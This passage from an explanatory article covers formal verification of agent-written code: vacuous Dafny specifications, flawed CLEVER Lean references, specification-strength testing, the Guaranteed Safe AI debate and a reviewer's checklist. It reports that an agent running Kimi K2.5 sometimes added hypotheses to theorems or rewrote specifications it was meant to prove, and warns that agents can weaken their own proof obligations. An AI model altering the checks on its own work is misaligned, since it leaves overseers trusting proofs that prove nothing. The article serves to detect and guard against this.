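Philipp estimates that this way of working takes 20 to 40 times less human effort than verification by hand. The estimate comes from FrodoKEM. A junior developer had spent about six weeks (240 hours) on a comparable program and proof, while supervising the agents took about six hours. Counting the time for review and for preparing the agents' instructions lowers the ratio from 40 to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only". It involves one developer and one program, and both proofs covered only run-time errors, so it provides little evidence about the effort needed to prove that a program does the right thing.

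The project's trusted base is large. GNATprove does not examine the code that obtains random numbers or handles network connections. The compiler is unverified, so it could introduce a fault into a correct program. Philipp measured whether the encryption leaks secrets through timing but did not prove that it doesn't. The agents also wrote many of the tests, which nobody audited separately. An agent that misreads a standard can build the same mistake into both the program and its tests.

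All of this concerns software that agents wrote, and nobody proved anything about how GPT-5.5 or Claude behaves. The lessons still apply to the programs that control agents. A proof that a payment gate has no run-time errors will succeed even if the gate reads the payer's name where it should read the payee's. An agent that proves its own actions safe could also weaken the obligation it has to prove. The Airlock prevents this by deriving each obligation itself.

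One of Philipp's best defences is harder to reproduce for a company's refund policy. Encryption standards come with published test answers and rival implementations, but a refund policy usually has neither, so somebody would have to work out the right decisions for a set of test cases by hand or pay for a second implementation.

### Verified programs with no postcondition

Three papers from 2026 measured how often specifications are missing, wrong or too weak. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a method that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula had published in 2025. A language model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes a program in Dafny, and software then translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues counted how many programs Dafny accepted and then looked at the postconditions of the accepted ones:

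| Benchmark | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to a separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

Dafny "verified" most of these programs without checking any claim about their results, though it did prove other properties, such as termination. A likely cause is the example in the prompt, which had no postcondition. It gave the expected results in statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The programs were mostly good, since 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests, but the proofs contributed little to that.

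The last column needs some caution because its check looks only for a reference to a named predicate or function in a separate specification file. The check would reject the useful postcondition "the result is 2x" if it stood alone, and would accept a named predicate that is always true. The middle column is better evidence, because a program with no postcondition cannot have a proof that its result is right.

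Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which requires each verified part of a program to have at least one postcondition that refers to the separate specification. On one Rust benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications could explain some of these failures. In the paper's example, the specification for "return the largest number" accepts any non-negative result, so a program that always returns 0 can pass verification. Faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain some failures, and the paper doesn't separate the causes.

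The remaining 1,316 programs on the second benchmark passed both verification and the tests. Vempaty and colleagues also checked these programs' specifications, partly by turning each postcondition into a test and trying it on correct and incorrect outputs. Only 535 of the specifications (40.7%) passed all the checks, so many of the programs had been proved against inadequate specifications even though they passed the tests.

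### Flawed specifications in a Lean benchmark

People also make such mistakes. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 programming problems, each with an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) had three AI agents write their own specifications from the descriptions and try to prove them equivalent to the references. When a proof failed, the agents had to explain why. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 references, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

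In 48 of the 80, the problem was a pitfall of writing in Lean. The most common one, in 15 problems, was "P and Q" where the author meant "if P then Q". Suppose a function has to return the sum of the digits of n if n is positive. With R for "the result is the digit sum", the two versions are

n > 0 → R

n > 0 ∧ R

The first imposes no requirement when n = 0. The second is false when n = 0 whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it for every input. In 21 problems, the specification had the wrong meaning, usually because its author had misread the description.

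Proving a program correct exposed only about half of the flaws. The agent running Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct for 34 of the 81 flawed problems (one of them has a faulty helper function), and the agents running GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 did so for 33 and 24. These proofs were easier when the error weakened the specification. The Claude agent succeeded on 13 of the 17 problems with such errors and 21 of the other 64. Comparing two specifications written separately from the same text found far more errors.

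That comparison can itself be vacuous. CLEVER asks for a proof that, for every program f,

(∀x. P(f, x)) ⇔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

where P and Q are the two specifications and x is the input. If no program can satisfy either one, both sides are false for every f, so the statement is true even if P and Q have nothing else in common. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. To prevent this, Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing P and Q input by input, or requiring a program that satisfies each of them.

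The two specifications can also differ without either being wrong. In 13 problems, the English description had a reasonable interpretation that differed from the reference specification. The reviewer then has to ask whoever wrote the requirement what they meant.

### Testing whether a specification allows more than one result

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, measure the strength of a specification without using the English text. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. If P is the precondition and Q the postcondition, the obligation for a strong specification is

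P(x) ∧ Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

One tool writes a small Dafny program that calls a method twice with the same input and asserts that the results are equal. Dafny analyses each call using only the method's contract, so if the proof succeeds, the contract allows only one result for that input.

If the proof fails, the tool looks for evidence that the specification is weak. It makes small changes to the method, keeps the versions that Dafny still accepts, and runs them on sample inputs until one gives a different output from the original. In one example, a method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its postcondition requires only that the answer isn't negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462, but a version that always returns 0 also passes verification. Anyone can confirm that the outputs differ by running both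 versions, without trusting the tool.

The tool settled 3,570 of 3,910 methods automatically, and the rest needed extra work. Overall, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak. The larger of the two source benchmarks deliberately includes a weak specification for each problem, so this rate is not typical. In that benchmark's single-method files, 359 specifications were labelled strong, all written by a language model asked for strong ones, but 252 of them (70.2%) were weak. In the other benchmark, 19 of the 185 specifications that people had labelled strong were weak.

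Specifications for agents often allow several results deliberately. The robot controller that Mitsch and colleagues verified may brake or accelerate when both are safe, so its specification would fail this test. The test suits parts of the system that should have one right answer, such as a gate's decision to allow or refuse a payment. A strong specification can also require the wrong answer, as Silva and colleagues found in one case.

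They also recount an earlier case involving IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. Its code made sure that each request took effect only once, but its specification did not require this. Other researchers disabled the part that discards repeated requests, and the system still passed verification. In a purchasing agent, the same gap could let an order go through twice.

### Proofs about effects in the outside world

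Software can at least check payment records, but researchers disagree about whether anyone can discharge obligations about physical or social effects. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues argued for doing so with three components: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof people can audit. The AI system's outputs would take effect only after passing this check. The main argument for this approach is that testing cannot cover every situation a powerful system might meet.

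In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for physics or biology, let alone society. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land. In an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk to a Mars mission, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Proving a new DNA sequence harmless would be harder still. Dickson argues that it would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

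Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied that nobody had proposed such a simulation. A biosafety board would list the safe sequences, and the proof would show only that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make anything else. That obligation is much easier to prove, but it leaves the board to decide which sequences are harmful.

Another co-author, Ammann (2025), gives a more general reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a world model can be inexact and still support a guarantee, provided it allows for everything that could really happen. In the robot proofs, for example, the robot does not need to predict where anyone will walk, as long as nobody moves faster than the speed limit V. Ammann adds that a guarantee can be an upper limit on a probability, and can cover a short period after which the system needs a new proof. Run-time monitors would catch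 cases where the model stops fitting.

The main question is whether people can find limits that are wide enough to be true and narrow enough to leave the system useful. If V were 50 m/s, the robot's proof would cover any pedestrian, but the robot would hardly ever move. One commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, doubts that such limits exist outside closed, well-understood settings and calls the programme "vaporware". The commenter also argues that run-time monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, but this objection is weaker because the guarantee depends on assumptions that the monitor checks.

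Another commenter asked how anyone could set such a limit for human psychology. In reply, someone proposed restricting how many bits of information an AI system may convey to people, and conceded that nobody knows a safe number. A limit of a few bits might be defensible, but it would rule out nearly everything people use language models for.

Since then, the main funder of this work, the UK research agency ARIA, has changed the direction of Safeguarded AI, the programme Dalrymple launched there. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) described calling off the selection process for TA2, one strand of the programme. It also widened the planned toolkit from the control of physical systems to other areas, including software and hardware verification. In 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page described a sharper focus on tools and cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* described a toolkit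 that fleets of AI agents would use to produce verified software and other artefacts. The programme has thus moved towards obligations about software, which even Dickson accepts that people can discharge. This was not an admission that world models had failed, since ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in AI and still funds real-world applications.

Dickson also predicted that AI would help more with proofs than with models and specifications. The evidence from 2026 only partly supports this. AI agents now discharge tens of thousands of obligations, and weak specifications are a common problem. But they also found the errors in CLEVER's specifications that its human authors had missed. Those specifications describe short programs, so this success is only weak evidence about models of biology or persuasion. For now, proofs about physical effects are most convincing when they depend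 on a few measurable quantities, such as speed and braking force, for which somebody can defend a limit.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can look for the faults described here in the following order. The early steps take little effort, and there is little point in testing a proof that rests on a hidden assumption.

1. List the axioms. In Lean, `#print axioms` does this for each theorem. In SPARK, search for `pragma Assume` and `SPARK_Mode => Off`, and in Dafny for `assume`, `{:axiom}` and `{:verify false}`. Every result needs an explanation. Code outside the proof also needs its own tests, because other proofs may rely on its contract.

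2. Fix the statements. Keep the approved specification, including every definition it uses, where the prover or agent cannot change it, and compare the final version with it character by character. In the CLEVER audit, the agent running Kimi K2.5 sometimes added a hypothesis to the theorem it had to prove or rewrote a specification. Sosso and colleagues had to add software that restored the original text.

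3. Seek a state that satisfies the assumptions. For the repaired purchasing agent, s = 60, r = 40, a = 35 and f = 2 satisfy all the invariants and the guard of Confirm, so the obligations for Confirm are not vacuous. Each event needs its own example, because a contradiction in one guard affects only that event. A quicker test is to ask the prover to prove "false" from the assumptions. If it succeeds, they contradict each other. If it fails, they may still do so, because the prover may have missed the contradiction.

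4. Plant a fault and confirm that an obligation fails. If the guard of Confirm is weakened from a + 5 ≤ r to a ≤ r, the obligation that r stays non-negative fails, as it should. Now suppose that Cancel no longer releases the reserved money. All 12 invariant obligations still hold, so none of the invariants requires the agent to release it. Plant at least one fault for each requirement, and choose faults that would matter to the people who use the system.

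5. Test against independent implementations. The second program should come from different people or a different AI system, working from the original written requirement. If both start from the same formal rules, they will share any mistake in those rules. For a payment gate, run both programs on the same recorded requests and investigate every disagreement. It also helps to compare the agent's totals with the shop's invoices.

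6. Name who answers for each assumption. For the purchasing agent, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Who answers for it | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fee is at most 5 | The shop's contract | The purchasing manager | When the shop changes its prices |
| s and r change together | Tests of the database transaction | The engineer in charge of the payment code | When that code changes |
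| The compiler translates the code correctly | Tests of the compiled program | The engineer who chooses the tools | When the compiler changes |
| A limit of 100 is what the owner wants | The owner's written approval | The owner of the budget | When the budget changes |

The person named as responsible for an assumption needs the authority to stop the agent if the assumption fails. If nobody is willing to take that responsibility, the reviewer should treat every claim that depends on the assumption as unproved.
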